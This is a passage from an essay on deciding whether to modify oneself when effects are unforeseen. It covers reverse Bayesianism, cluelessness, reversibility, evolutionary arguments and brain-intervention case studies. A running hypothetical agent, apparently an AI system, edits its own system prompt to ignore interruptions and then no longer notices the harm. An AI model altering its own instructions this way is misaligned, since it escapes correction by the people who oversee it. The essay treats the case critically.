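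De Canson seems right about the probability. An agent that has made forty similar edits, four of which led to surprises, can roughly estimate a 10 per cent chance that the next one will too, though its record omits any surprise it failed to notice. The average value of a surprise is harder to estimate, because a single very large loss matters more than many trivial surprises and may not have happened yet.

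### What survives a discovery

Karni and Vierø's own proposal concerns what the agent should do once it becomes aware of something new. In their reverse Bayesianism, the relative odds of the old possibilities stay the same:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $P^{+}$ those after it, and $A$ and $B$ are old possibilities that exclude each other.

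Suppose an agent thinks a modification has a 60 per cent chance of making it faster without extra errors, a 30 per cent chance of making it faster with extra errors, and a 10 per cent chance of having no effect. It then discovers a fourth possible outcome and assigns it 20 per cent. The original probabilities shrink proportionally, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. The agent still considers the first outcome twice as likely as the second, so its earlier reasoning remains useful.

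The rule doesn't determine the 20 per cent. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and argue that ordinary Bayesianism is no better in this respect, because it doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities. Without that figure, however, the rule is nearly useless before the discovery, when the agent has to decide whether to change. It offers only some assurance that a surprise will leave the comparisons among listed effects intact.

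Even this assurance is unreliable. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, which he had not thought of. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the odds between two old possibilities have changed without his being irrational. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only when the discovery is irrelevant to the possibilities being compared.

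Discovering a side effect of self-modification will often be relevant, because the side effect is evidence about how the modification works. When the distractible agent finds that its edit muted distress, it should suspect that the edit also muted other useful interruptions, and so raise its estimate of the odds of careless work relative to accurate work.

Other theorists have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He separates revising the agent's set of possibilities from extending its beliefs to the new set, and argues that a theory of revision has to come first. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities that the agent had taken seriously. Both proposals concern what happens after the agent becomes aware of something new.

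### Planning to be surprised

An agent deciding whether to change itself needs advice it can use beforehand. *Beyond Uncertainty* starts from a puzzle about such advice: growth in awareness always surprises an agent, yet agents apparently learn when to expect it. A person may be sure that her first year abroad will teach her something she hasn't imagined, even if she has no idea what.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, show how such a person could put a value on the catch-all. She should ask how someone exactly like her, except more aware, would judge it. If she is unsure, she averages over the possible judgements:

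$$v(f(E)) = \sum_i P(v_i^{+})\,v_i^{+}(f(E))$$

The left side is the value she now assigns to the outcome of option $f$ if event $E$ occurs, where $E$ may be the catch-all. Each $v_i^{+}$ is a way she might value that outcome once she is more aware.

Suppose a change has a listed gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a surprise. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its more aware self would value the surprise at −300, a 30 per cent chance of 0 and a 20 per cent chance of +100. The average is −130, which is below the threshold of −90, so the agent should decline the change. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−130) = −4.

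The formula requires that only the agent's awareness grows, which is a serious restriction for self-modification, where something else is supposed to change. The distractible agent's successor has lived with the edit for months, but it has also stopped caring about interruptions of every kind, so it isn't simply a better-informed version of the original. Steele and Stefánsson say that in such cases the agent should defer only to more enlightened future selves. In practice, the agent could imagine a version of itself that had watched others make the edit but hadn't made it itself.

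The agent still needs some basis for the possible judgements, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest its record in similar decisions. They build on work by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who discuss interventions in the environment and propose a version of Murphy's law in which the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson should vary with the type of decision. Someone changing career, for example, may learn from experience that surprises can be moderately good or moderately bad.

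Karni and Vierø (2016) take a more general approach, in which an agent has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences and assigns a utility to them in advance. Steele and Stefánsson treat valuing surprise in itself as a last resort, since it ignores what the surprise might be about. A record of surprises from similar edits is more informative, but an agent trying a new kind of edit may have to rely on its general attitude to the unknown.

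### Do unknown harms and benefits cancel in expectation?

The strongest objection to the argument is that an agent has no reason to expect unknown effects to be bad rather than good, so it may ignore them and decide based on the effects it has listed.

The objection comes from a debate about morality. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't know the overall consequences of our actions, because so many actions affect who will be born. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* describes the foreseeable consequences as "a drop in the ocean". Lenman took this to undermine consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

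Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out best, but she argues that expected values can still guide us. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out exactly when we compare the acts' expected values. That leaves only foreseeable effects, which include any effect we have reason to think more likely after one act than after the other.

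Lenman objects to assigning equal probabilities wherever the evidence favours neither side, because this principle of indifference gives contradictory answers when one divides up the possibilities in different ways. If you know nothing about a book's colour, red gets a probability of a half when you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a tenth when you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People rely on indifference when they bet on an unfamiliar coin, as do medical statisticians when they start from a flat prior. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with her that invisible high stakes don't undermine ordinary expected-value verdicts.

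Greaves's argument works for the old lady because for any story in which helping her across the road leads to some unforeseen harm, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Most self-changes lack this symmetry. Editing a mind may break something that currently works, and there is no equally plausible story in which leaving the mind unedited breaks the same thing in the same way. An edit may also remove a hidden fault that would otherwise remain. So the agent has reasons both for and against the edit, but they are of different kinds.

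Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and she doesn't think indifference resolves it. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Evaluators count the child deaths the nets prevent, but preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad, and no obvious way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a wider problem than she allows.

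Greaves tentatively suggests that such an agent should have a set of probability functions instead of a single one. In the earlier example, the listed gain is 10 and there is a 10 per cent chance of an unlisted gain of 200. If the evidence supports any probability between 5 and 20 per cent for an unlisted loss of 200, the expected value of the change ranges from −10 to 20. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every function in the set, so the agent may either change or stay as it is. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one function, so it forbids both. She also takes seriously the sceptical reply that the agent should just settle on a probability and act on it.

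The lack of a mirror image means that the agent can't assume unknown effects balance, but it doesn't show that they lean towards harm. The agent needs evidence of their direction, which may come from its own record, other people's experience of the same change, or evidence that changes to a finely tuned system tend to do damage. In the running example, evidence that unknown effects lean towards the loss by more than five percentage points would be enough to reverse the decision.

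### Undoing the change, or waiting

Even if unknown harms and benefits are exactly symmetric, the agent has reason to care whether it can undo the change. Take the symmetric gamble, with a 10 per cent chance each of losing and gaining an extra 200. If the agent can't go back, the gamble is worth 10. If it can see how things turned out and undo a bad result at no cost, it replaces the −190 with 0, and the gamble is worth

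$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 210 = 29$$

If the agent can undo the change, a wide spread of possible effects is an advantage, because the agent can keep the surprising gains and discard the surprising losses. When the only possible surprise is a loss, being able to undo the change raises its value from −10 to 9. Unknown effects are therefore a reason to avoid irreversible changes and, to some extent, to try reversible ones.

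An agent benefits from being able to reverse a change only if it notices the loss and still wants to undo it. The distractible agent could have restored its old prompt at any time, but it no longer saw anything wrong. In practice, its gamble was worth 10 or −10, as if the edit had been permanent. An agent can protect itself by setting a date to reverse the change, or by giving someone else the authority to reverse it.

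Waiting has a similar value if the agent learns something in the meantime. If a delay would reveal for certain which result it would get, the agent should accept any cost up to 19 in the symmetric case. In the loss-only case it should accept any cost up to 9, because without the information its best choice is to stay as it is. A less reliable test is worth much less. Suppose a trial exposes the loss only half the time and the agent goes ahead whenever the trial finds nothing. The loss-only change is then worth

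$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-190) = -0.5$$

Even before counting the cost of the trial, the agent would do slightly better by staying as it is.

Letting others make the change first may help more than a longer trial, because they will run into effects that nobody was testing for. This doesn't help if everybody waits, or if the mind being changed is unlike any other.

### When the argument forbids too much

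An agent that counts the unknown effects of changing but not those of staying the same will refuse nearly every change. If it attaches a 10 per cent chance of an unlisted loss of 200 to any change, it will reject every change with a listed gain below 20, whether that is therapy or a language course. It will refuse to become less distractible, but it would also have refused to become more distractible if it had started out less distractible. Its decisions therefore favour whatever state it started in, and starting in a state is no evidence that the state is good.

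Staying the same also has unlisted effects. A habit that suits a person at thirty may ruin her health at fifty, and an AI system that never changes may meet requests that its designers didn't foresee. For this reason, Steele and Stefánsson's decision table has a catch-all column for both options, having a child and remaining childless. Suppose the unlisted loss of 200 has a probability of 10 per cent if the agent changes and 8 per cent if it doesn't. The advantage of changing is

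$$10 - 0.10 \times 200 + 0.08 \times 200 = 6$$

and the agent should go ahead. Only the *extra* risk counts against the change.

An agent in a bad state usually has a larger listed gain from leaving it, and may have less to lose from unlisted effects. A woman who is losing her health and her job to addiction has less to lose from a surprising side effect of treatment than someone whose life is going well. If the listed gain from treatment is 50 points, she should refuse only if treatment raises the risk of a 200-point loss by more than 25 percentage points. For an agent in a tolerable state with a listed gain of 10, the threshold is five percentage points.

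## Why do changes to one part of a brain disturb others?

Minds that people have already altered offer evidence about whether the unforeseen effects of self-modification tend to be harmful. Geneticists, surgeons and other doctors have been changing brains for decades. Some of these changes caused losses that nobody predicted, while others went better than many people feared.

A few bad cases would prove little without a reason to expect brain modifications to harm more often than they help. Yudkowsky gave such a reason in *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), an essay for people who hope to become more intelligent by modifying their brains.

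### Parts that evolved around each other

A mutation that altered one part of an ancestral brain tended to spread only if the altered part worked well with the rest of the brain at the time. Each part therefore depends on the others behaving roughly as usual. Yudkowsky describes the present brain as the environment to which each of its parts is adapted. Even if an enlarged region works well itself, it may send its neighbours signals they have never had to handle.

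Yudkowsky argues that thousands of generations of testing make a design robust only over the range of conditions tested. Brains cope with the death of single neurons because neurons have always died. They may also cope with something new if a solution to an old problem happens to cover it, but often it doesn't. As evidence of fragility he cites psychosis, which can be caused by drugs, brain tumours or just lack of sleep. The main hypotheses he mentions trace it to subtle imbalances in the brain's chemical signals.

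He also argues that the danger grows with each modification, because a brain that has absorbed several changes has less tolerance left for the next. Suppose two agents each make ten changes. For one agent, every change has a 5 per cent chance of breaking something. For the other, the risk starts at 5 per cent and rises by five points each time. Their chances of getting through all ten unharmed are

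$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_{k=1}^{10}(1-0.05k) \approx 0.03$$

After three changes, the chances of no harm are still 86 and 73 per cent, so three successes in a row are very weak evidence of which of the two an agent is.

The essay has no measurements of how quickly tolerance runs out, and the risk might not rise at all. The runner on hormone treatment regained their balance within months, which suggests that a brain can adapt to one change before the next one. An agent that waits between changes may recover some of its tolerance.

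### Williams syndrome, then and now

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. He describes people with the syndrome as extremely sociable, unafraid of strangers in childhood, and often early and fluent talkers, although they struggle with arithmetic and simple problems about shapes. He adopts the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that the back of the brain is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, dominate more than they should. The frontal cortex grew during human evolution, but on Deacon's account, enlarging it further to become cleverer could upset the same balance.

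Later research has cast doubt on the details. Jon Brock's *Language abilities in Williams syndrome* (2007) reviewed the evidence and concluded that most language skills in people with the syndrome are about what one would expect from their other abilities, except for some aspects of vocabulary. Children with the syndrome usually start talking late.

People with Williams syndrome really are unusually sociable, but the explanation has changed. In *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome*, Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2005) scanned people while they looked at threatening faces and threatening scenes. In people with the syndrome, the amygdala, a region that responds to danger, reacted less than usual to the faces and more than usual to the scenes. It also interacted abnormally with the part of the frontal cortex that normally helps regulate it. These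 findings fit the tendency of people with the syndrome to trust strangers but worry a great deal about other things, and they suggest faulty regulation rather than frontal dominance.

So Yudkowsky's general claim, that a trait can depend on the relation between brain regions, still holds without the mechanism he proposed. But the syndrome is weak evidence about the effects of enhancement. People with the syndrome lack more than twenty genes from conception, so their brains develop without them, whereas an adult who alters one chemical does so in a brain that has already developed.

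### Why haven't we evolved this already?

An argument that every part of the brain depends on every other would count against all changes equally, so it could not identify the promising ones. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg proposed a test for doing so, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They ask of any proposed enhancement: if it would be so good for us, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They define an enhancement as a change that improves some subsystem beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity, whether or not it leaves the person better off overall.

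A good answer falls into one of three classes. *Changed trade-offs* are balances that evolved under conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is a small one now. *Value discordance* is the gap between reproduction, which natural selection favours, and what people care about. It is no surprise that humans did not evolve a way to switch off their fertility, but contraception is still useful.

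The remaining class, *evolutionary restrictions*, covers traits that natural selection could not produce even where they would have helped. No organism can grow a titanium skeleton, for example. Because selection works by small steps, it can also get stuck. The human appendix may persist because a slightly smaller one becomes infected more often, even if having none would be better. Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

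A toy model shows what the three classes have in common. Let a trait's present setting be 0 and its best setting, by the agent's own values and in today's world, be $d$. Suppose that the cost of being away from the best setting grows with the square of the distance. Moving the trait by $s$ is then an improvement only if

$$(s-d)^2 < d^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 0 < s < 2d$$

If the trait is already at its best setting, $d$ is zero and every change makes things worse, so unknown effects on a well-tuned system need not balance out. Each class of answer is a reason to think $d$ is not zero, and it should also indicate the direction of the best setting.

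A drug that improves concentration would come close to giving the distractible agent what it wanted. The drug acts on chemicals that the brain already makes, so natural selection could presumably have produced the same effect. Changed trade-offs are therefore a better explanation than an evolutionary restriction for why it did not. Someone who ignored everything except one task would once have been in danger from predators and enemies, and few tasks rewarded hours of attention to abstract material. Office work rewards that attention and carries little of that danger. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, adds that drugs such as methylphenidate can sustain focused effort at the expense of more relaxed thought that takes in one's surroundings.

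The drug passes the test because one reason for distractibility, the need to notice predators, no longer applies in an office. But distractibility may have other uses that still matter there, such as noticing when a colleague is upset. The older chapter warns that evolution may have had more than one sufficient reason for leaving a trait alone. Passing the test therefore removes one ground for suspicion but does not show that the drug is safe.

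Asking what distractibility was good for also helps an agent list the effects of a change. It leads the agent to consider the job the old mechanism did, which is the category its list was missing.

When no answer comes to mind, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution rather than refusal, because earlier uses of the same intervention or experiments on animals may be reassuring. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the test assumes evolution makes everything optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find where evolution falls short, so anyone who overrates evolution will merely raise too many false alarms. This reply fairly defends the changes that pass the test, but a false alarm can still do harm if it keeps someone from a treatment that would have helped.

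### Mice that learned faster

In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his team, then at Princeton, announced a strain of mice that seemed to have better memories and no drawbacks. They had given the mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. As *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains, this receptor is a coincidence detector. It opens only when the chemical glutamate binds to it while the receiving cell is already electrically active, and the calcium that then flows in starts the changes behind learning. The extra NR2B in effect made the detector more sensitive.

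Lehrer (2009), in *Small, furry … and smart*, reports that the mice, nicknamed Doogie, did better than normal ones at finding a hidden platform in a pool, recognising objects, learning two kinds of fear, and unlearning fear. Most mice need at least six sessions to remember where the platform is, but the Doogie mouse Lehrer describes needed three. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, later reported a memory gain from extra NR2B in rats, so the benefit was not limited to one strain.

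Researchers at Washington University in St Louis then tested the mice for pain. *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001) reports extra NR2B activity in two forebrain regions that process pain, but not in the spinal cord. *Analgesics for Algernon* (Weiss, 2001) describes how the team heated the animals' tails, poked their foot pads with stiff fibres and injected irritants into their paws. The Doogie mice responded to brief pain as ordinary mice did, but more strongly to lasting pain. According to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, they reacted more strongly in the last phase after an injection of formalin, and were more sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that causes prolonged inflammation.

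Tsien told Weiss that he wasn't convinced the mice felt more pain, but a later experiment on animals without the added gene makes the link between NR2B and pain harder to dismiss. Inflammation raised NR2B levels in one of the two pain regions, and *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that blocking NR2B there with drugs reduced the animals' sensitivity to touch.

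This harm was in an unlisted category for the researchers who ran the five tests, which all concerned learning and memory, so more mazes would not have revealed it. But pain researchers suspected it in advance, because they already thought that the same receptor controlled persistent pain. The evolutionary test would have helped too. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the modification reversed a change that NMDA receptors normally undergo as the brain develops. A species that can lower a receptor's sensitivity with age could presumably also have kept it high, which should have made people ask what the lower setting was for.

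In other mouse strains, the drawback was more closely related to the benefit. One strain learned well but feared fairly harmless stimuli. Others solved complex mazes but struggled with simple ones, which the neuroscientist Alcino Silva attributed to their remembering too much. *Gene Variants Force Mental Trade-Offs* (2008), from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes mice that lacked the COMT gene, which affects how the brain clears dopamine. They had better working memory but coped worse with stress and pain, while mice with too much of one version of the gene showed the reverse. Human studies had already suggested this trade-off.

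### An operation for epilepsy

Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., had seizures so severe that he couldn't work. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became far less frequent, but Molaison unexpectedly lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events. Until his death in 2008, he forgot conversations within minutes and did not learn to recognise people he met after the operation.

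Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957), along with nine other patients who had had operations in the same region. The patients with severe memory loss had lost much of the hippocampus on both sides. Molaison's IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 afterwards, so a standard intelligence test would not have shown that the operation had harmed him.

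This comes closer to true unawareness than the pain in the mice. Surgeons knew that brain operations could damage memory in general, but they lacked the idea that one structure might be necessary for forming new memories but not for keeping old ones or for reasoning. Much of that idea came from studying Molaison. Scoville had operated on this region in psychotic patients before, but many were too disturbed for anyone to test their memory properly, so the loss was hard to see and the earlier operations gave false reassurance.

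Scoville and Milner called the operation "frankly experimental" and justified it on the grounds that seizures had badly disabled the patient. As with the woman in treatment for addiction, someone who is badly off has more to gain from a change, but that doesn't limit what they can lose. Few people would accept this loss in exchange for fewer seizures.

### Gambling on a drug for Parkinson's disease

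Parkinson's disease kills cells that supply dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, relieve stiffness and slowness. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these impulse-control disorders.

The largest survey of the problem, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010), assessed 3,090 treated patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada for four such disorders, and 13.6 per cent had at least one. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent among those on other treatments, or about one extra case for every ten patients on an agonist.

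The survey measured patients only once and the drugs were not assigned at random, so some of the gap could reflect who gets which prescription. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018), a French study that followed 411 people in the early years of the disease, found a larger gap. Over five years, about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. The behaviour gradually went away among patients who stopped the drug, which is hard to explain if the disease itself was the cause.

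A likely mechanism is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In its early stages, Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine supply of the movement circuits more than that of the reward circuits. Because a pill reaches both, a dose that restores the movement circuits can be too much for the reward circuits.

Part of this category was already known, because doctors had noticed heightened sexual drive in some patients on levodopa, an older dopamine treatment, from around 1970. Reports of gambling became frequent only after 2000, years after the first agonists came into use. Patients had reasons to keep quiet about their losses and no particular reason to connect gambling with a pill for stiffness. Doctors who asked about nausea and hallucinations did not hear about the gambling. The rates above come from researchers who asked every patient about it directly.

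### A feared harm that failed to appear

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, acts on the brain's nicotine receptors, which also affect mood and attention. Soon after it went on sale in 2006, doctors and users reported depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, and in 2009 the US drug regulator required it to carry the agency's most serious warning. The reports were hard to interpret because smokers have more mental illness than other people, and giving up nicotine makes many of them miserable even without the drug.

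A randomised trial could separate these causes. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch* (Anthenelli et al., 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of psychiatric disorder.

| Moderate or severe psychiatric events | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
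| Smokers with no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Smokers with a psychiatric history | 6.5% | 4.9% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance, though a small real effect is also possible. In the last four weeks of treatment, about a third of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes, compared with an eighth of those on placebo. The regulator removed its warning later that year.

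Few people outside medicine know this story. Writers retell Molaison's case and the Doogie mice because the results were surprising, so those cases can't show how often changes to a brain have unexpected effects. Lehrer counted at least 33 strains of mice with improved learning or memory and reported drawbacks in only some of them.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a strain with no reported harm may never have been tested for pain. The pain in the Doogie mice existed from the start, but only researchers with a different interest found it. So the famous cases overstate how often changes go wrong in ways that anyone notices, while the strains with no reported harm may understate how often changes go wrong at all. We can't calculate a rate from either group, but the cases do show that an intervention can pass every test of its intended benefit and still do serious harm elsewhere.

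### Robustness, modularity and cheap food

Biologists could object that Yudkowsky makes living things sound far more fragile than they are. In *Towards a theory of biological robustness* (2007), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano treats robustness as a fundamental characteristic of living things. People survive large strokes and regain some of the abilities they lost, and millions drink coffee every day without losing their sanity.

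The objection correctly rules out the idea that any small change would make a brain fail. But Kitano also argues that systems which evolve robustness against some disturbances tend to be fragile against others, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim about the tested range. A system that resists disturbance will also resist improvement, so the brain may adjust to a change and cancel its intended effect, as it does when regular coffee drinkers need a cup to feel normal.

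Modularity is the better objection. Surgeons can transplant a kidney because it does a fairly self-contained job through a few connections, and brains have some of this structure too. Molaison lost one ability but kept his intelligence, vocabulary and older memories. Milner later found that he could even learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, improving over several days without remembering that he had practised. If every part of his brain had depended equally on every other part, he could not have lost one ability and kept so many others.

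How much modularity matters becomes clearer if the toy model includes side effects. Suppose a change moves the target trait to its best setting, one unit away, and so gains 1. It also shifts $k$ other traits, all of them already at their best settings, by 0.2 each. The net gain is

$$1 - k \times 0.2^2 = 1 - 0.04k$$

With five such traits the change is still worth 0.8. With 25 it is worth nothing. A half-sized version of the same change moves the target by 0.5 and the other 25 traits by 0.1 each, and is worth

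$$(1 - 0.5^2) - 25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$$

A small dose can therefore be worthwhile when a full one is not, because the harm from side effects shrinks faster than the benefit as the dose falls. This holds only if harm grows smoothly with the size of the change, so it would not apply to a seizure or psychosis that starts suddenly at some threshold.

According to the resource objection, many of the limits on brain evolution no longer apply. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60 per cent of its metabolism. Meeting that demand was once dangerous for mother and child, and the birth canal limited the size of the head. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. An intervention whose only drawback was a need for a few hundred extra calories a day would suit most people well.

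Bostrom and Sandberg approve of changes whose only drawback is higher energy use, but they do not extend this approval to sleeping less. If sleep served only to save energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, but it has other functions that scientists poorly understand. The Doogie mice are a similar case, since extra food would not relieve their pain. Researchers therefore have to check, for each trait, whether energy use is the only drawback.

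### Trained networks and modular software

Part of this argument also applies to trained neural networks, although they did not evolve. Training adjusts a network's weights together, so the value of each depends on the others, and it tests the combination only on the situations in the training data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated one consequence in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. Learning the second set of sums quickly destroyed its knowledge of the first, because both depended on the same weights.

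Networks can also tolerate large changes. Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cut an image-recognition network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. They deleted the weakest connections, then retrained the network so that the remaining ones could adapt.

Overall accuracy can hide a loss, though. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) compared networks before and after this kind of deletion. Average accuracy barely changed, but the errors fell disproportionately on certain classes and on unusual images. An engineer who checked only the average would miss this, just as a doctor who gave Molaison only an IQ test would have missed his memory loss.

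The evolutionary challenge has a counterpart for trained networks. If an edit would improve the network, why did training not produce it? The network may now do a job it wasn't trained for, training may have rewarded something other than what its users want, or training may have stopped too soon. These explanations match the three classes. If none of them applies, the apparent improvement deserves a closer look.

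Engineers can change modular software more confidently than a brain. If they replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one that returns the same list for every input, the rest of the program gets the same results as before. Yudkowsky relied on this contrast when he compared AI with humans. He thought a cleanly designed, modular AI could make a billion upgrades in sequence with guarantees of correctness, while a human who upgraded his own brain by trial and error would risk going mad. Some kinds of madness might take time to show, even if he tested the changes on a copy first.

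However, a guarantee covers only the conditions written into it, and modules, too, are tested only over certain ranges. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried guidance software from Ariane 4. One unchanged routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a measure of horizontal speed into a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 had never exceeded that limit in flight. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal speed, so the conversion failed, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch.

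Current AI agents combine modular and non-modular parts. Engineers can replace the tools and schedulers one at a time, but the language model processes all of its instructions together. An instruction in the system prompt to ignore interruptions may therefore affect more than how the model handles noise, even though it has its own line in a file and looks like a separate part.

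## Should a change be judged by the standards held before it or after it?

Even an agent that could foresee every effect of an edit would have to judge whether those effects were good, and the edit may change how it judges. Suppose a woman reads her husband's messages and lies awake when he is late home. She takes a pill that permanently removes jealousy, and she stops doing both. A year later, she is glad she took it.

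Perhaps her jealousy was groundless and only made her miserable. Or perhaps her husband was having affairs, which she would have minded terribly before the pill stopped her minding. Suppose these cases were equally likely beforehand, and she had a 95 per cent chance of ending up glad in the first and a 90 per cent chance in the second. Her gladness then raises the probability that her jealousy was groundless from 50 per cent to only 51. Her gladness after taking a headache tablet would be much stronger evidence that it had worked, because the tablet doesn't change her standards. If she had a 95 per cent chance of being glad when the tablet worked and a 20 per cent chance when it didn't, her gladness would raise the probability that it worked from 50 to 83 per cent.

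Her reasons are more informative than her verdict. If she says she sleeps better and her husband turned out to be faithful, her old self would have counted both as benefits. But if she says his affairs no longer bother her, her old self might have been horrified.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks when expecting to be glad of a choice is a good reason to make it. It seems to be a good reason for her to stay in and work on a paper instead of going to a film. It plainly isn't a good reason to take a drug that would lead her into terrible choices while keeping her happy with them. Harman sets aside such unreasonable gladness, but expecting to be reasonably glad isn't always enough either. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad that he exists, yet it doesn't follow that she should conceive now. She could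 also expect to be glad if she waited, so the same reasoning would support both conceiving now and waiting.

Harman suggests that the reasoning seems to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later have a reasonable preference, and that you will then be no worse at knowing and evaluating things, you should have that preference now. The woman with the pill can't assume that she will be no worse at evaluating things, because that is part of what she needs to find out.

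### Choosing to become a vampire

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot make some of life's biggest choices in the usual way, by imagining how each option would turn out and picking the best. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she illustrates this with an offer from Dracula. You have one chance to become a vampire, with new powers and a diet of blood. A friend who has already accepted tells you that he found the blood disgusting at first, that only a vampire can understand the value of being one, and that he is sure you will be happy.

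Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this any other way. Tasting a new fruit can do this. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central to what you care about. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks having a child or emigrating can too.

Each kind of transformation creates a different problem for expected utility theory, which requires a number for every outcome. You don't know what life as a vampire is like, so you can't assign it a number on that basis. Even if you could, your present self and the vampire might assign it different numbers, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

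The jealousy pill mainly raises a conflict between the values a person holds before the change and those they hold after it. Most jealous people have some idea of what life without jealousy feels like, because they have calm days. Someone deciding whether to gain a new sense has no comparable experience to draw on. Still, neither person has necessarily overlooked a kind of consequence. Someone considering becoming a vampire, for example, may include "what it will be like" among the considerations without knowing what value to give it.

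### Asking those who have already changed

Several philosophers reply that people can learn more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence about what being a parent is like. Paul answers that if the experience was similar enough, parenthood would not be transformative for that person, which preserves her claim but applies it to fewer people.

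Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination for failures to foresee such consequences. Most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Anyone could work this out by thinking about the length of the neck, without knowing anything about a giraffe's inner life. The distractible agent's coldness to its colleague was likewise foreseeable but overlooked.

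Another reply relies on testimony. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, because you know the experience will be good even if you don't know what it will be like. Paul objects that you would not be choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She also thinks a personally significant choice is authentic only if you assign the values yourself. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) disputes how far evidence from other people should guide such choices, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists him among those who think testimony can be enough.

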